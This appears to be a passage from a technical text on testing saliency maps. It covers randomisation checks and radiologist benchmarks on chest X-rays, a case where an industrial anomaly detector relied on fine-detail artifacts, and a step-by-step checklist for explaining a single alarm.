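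Arun and colleagues also randomised the classifier's weights from the top down. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps from the trained and fully randomised classifiers fell below the average for 50 pairs of different X-rays, the kind of baseline recommended earlier. XRAI, the best method for finding the abnormality, failed on both datasets, while Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both.

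Guided backpropagation's pass is surprising because Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that its map of a hand X-ray survived full randomisation. One possible reason is that chests look alike, so maps of different patients may already be similar, which would make the threshold easy to reach. Arun and colleagues' pneumonia results also suggest caution. Although randomising the network changed the guided maps, they located the abnormality about as well as those from the trained network (p = 0.6). By contrast, Grad-CAM and plain gradients located pneumonia better with trained weights.

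Retraining also changed the maps. For pneumothorax, maps from two separately trained classifiers with the same architecture had an SSIM of 0.64 for XRAI and 0.18 for SmoothGrad, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained to outline the abnormality. This does not prove the maps wrong, because the two classifiers may have relied on different regions. Still, an operator might see the explanation change after a routine retraining even if the alarm stays the same.

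A chest tube is a strong hint that a patient has a pneumothorax, but much of the tube may lie outside the mask. A map that marked the tube could correctly show what the classifier used and still score badly against the mask, as Arun and colleagues point out.

### Comparing Grad-CAM with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested how close saliency maps come to a human expert in locating findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on images from the CheXpert dataset as the reference. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which shows how far experts disagree. Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods, averaging over 30 networks for each combination of method and architecture. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best.

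In the preprint, Grad-CAM was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists on intersection over union and 29.4% worse on hit rate. The hit rate is how often a map's brightest pixel falls inside the reference outline.

Results for individual findings differed widely from the averages. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred several times in one image. Scratches and pinholes also fit this description.

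Good classification did not guarantee a good map. The classifier recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's brightest pixel was on the device only 35.7% of the time. Missed findings do not explain this gap, because the comparison covered only images in which the classifier had found the abnormality. Maps did tend to be better when the classifier was more confident.

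Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network or the mapping method causes the mismatch between the map and the region radiologists outlined. An occlusion test could help. If replacing the radiologists' region lowers the output and replacing the map's region doesn't, the map is probably wrong. If the reverse happens, the network may be using something the radiologists didn't outline. For users who mainly want to locate the abnormality, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate it.

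### A good detector with the wrong reasons

The clearest case of a map exposing a flaw in an anomaly detector comes from Kauffmann and colleagues (2024). Their pixel-distance detector did surprisingly well on five MVTec AD products (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), with an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found.

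An ordinary pixel map would probably have reassured most users, because it marked the real defects and only some of the background. To find out why the background contributed, Kauffmann and colleagues also divided the score by frequency, from broad changes in brightness to the finest detail. This works because a squared distance can be split along any complete set of perpendicular directions without changing its total.

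| Way of splitting | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pixel | $0.3^2=0.09$ | $0.1^2=0.01$ | 0.10 |
| By frequency | shared change, $(0.3+0.1)^2/2=0.08$ | fine detail, $(0.3-0.1)^2/2=0.02$ | 0.10 |

In the real detector, this split showed that the background's share came mostly from fine detail, which led to the resizing experiment described earlier. The table gives the F1 scores before and after the change.

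| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Pixel distance, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Pixel distance, with a blur added at the input | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, with a blur added at the input | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Absolute differences make the problem worse because they give more weight to many tiny deviations spread over the background. Blurring the image removes the fine detail before it reaches the detector, and this fixed nearly all of the problem. The map led to a prediction, the prediction came true, and a repair based on it worked. Together these steps are convincing evidence, though each would have been much weaker alone.

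The size of the drop may be specific to this setup. The smoother images had lower anomaly scores, so more defects fell below the threshold, and resetting the threshold might reverse part of the drop. The five products were also the ones on which the simple detector did best.

### A checklist for one alarm

The engineer can run the weight test, the localisation controls and the planted faults once for each detector and mapping method, and again after a major change. The following steps are for a single alarm.

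1. **Reproduce the alarm.** Run the complete detector again and write down the score and threshold. If the score has changed, find out why before making a map.
2. **Check the target.** Confirm that the differentiated number equals the anomaly score and rises for defects. Nudge the input and compare the change in score with the change the plain gradient predicts.
3. **Make the map on the fixed colour scale.** Put a map of a normal part beside it. If both light up in the same places, those places probably say little about this alarm.
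4. **Look for an edge drawing.** Compare the map with the output of an edge detector. If they match closely, rely on the next steps rather than on the picture.
5. **Replace the marked region with normal content.** Score the image again and compare the fall with the falls for random regions of the same size. Paste the same content into a normal image to check that it doesn't raise the score there.
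6. **See whether the alarm has gone.** If it has, the marked region was necessary for the alarm. If the score fell but the alarm stayed on, replace more regions in order of rank.
7. **If the alarm persists, look for a cause without a location.** Check the lamp, the camera position, the focus and the resizing code. Score some recent parts known to be sound, since a general rise in their scores points to the set-up.
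8. **Paste the marked region into a normal image.** An alarm there shows that the region is sufficient to cause one.
9. **Give the operator the numbers with the map.** "Replacing this area lowers the score from 47 to 16, and the threshold is 25" is more useful than a red spot. If replacing the area made no difference, don't show the map as the reason for the alarm.
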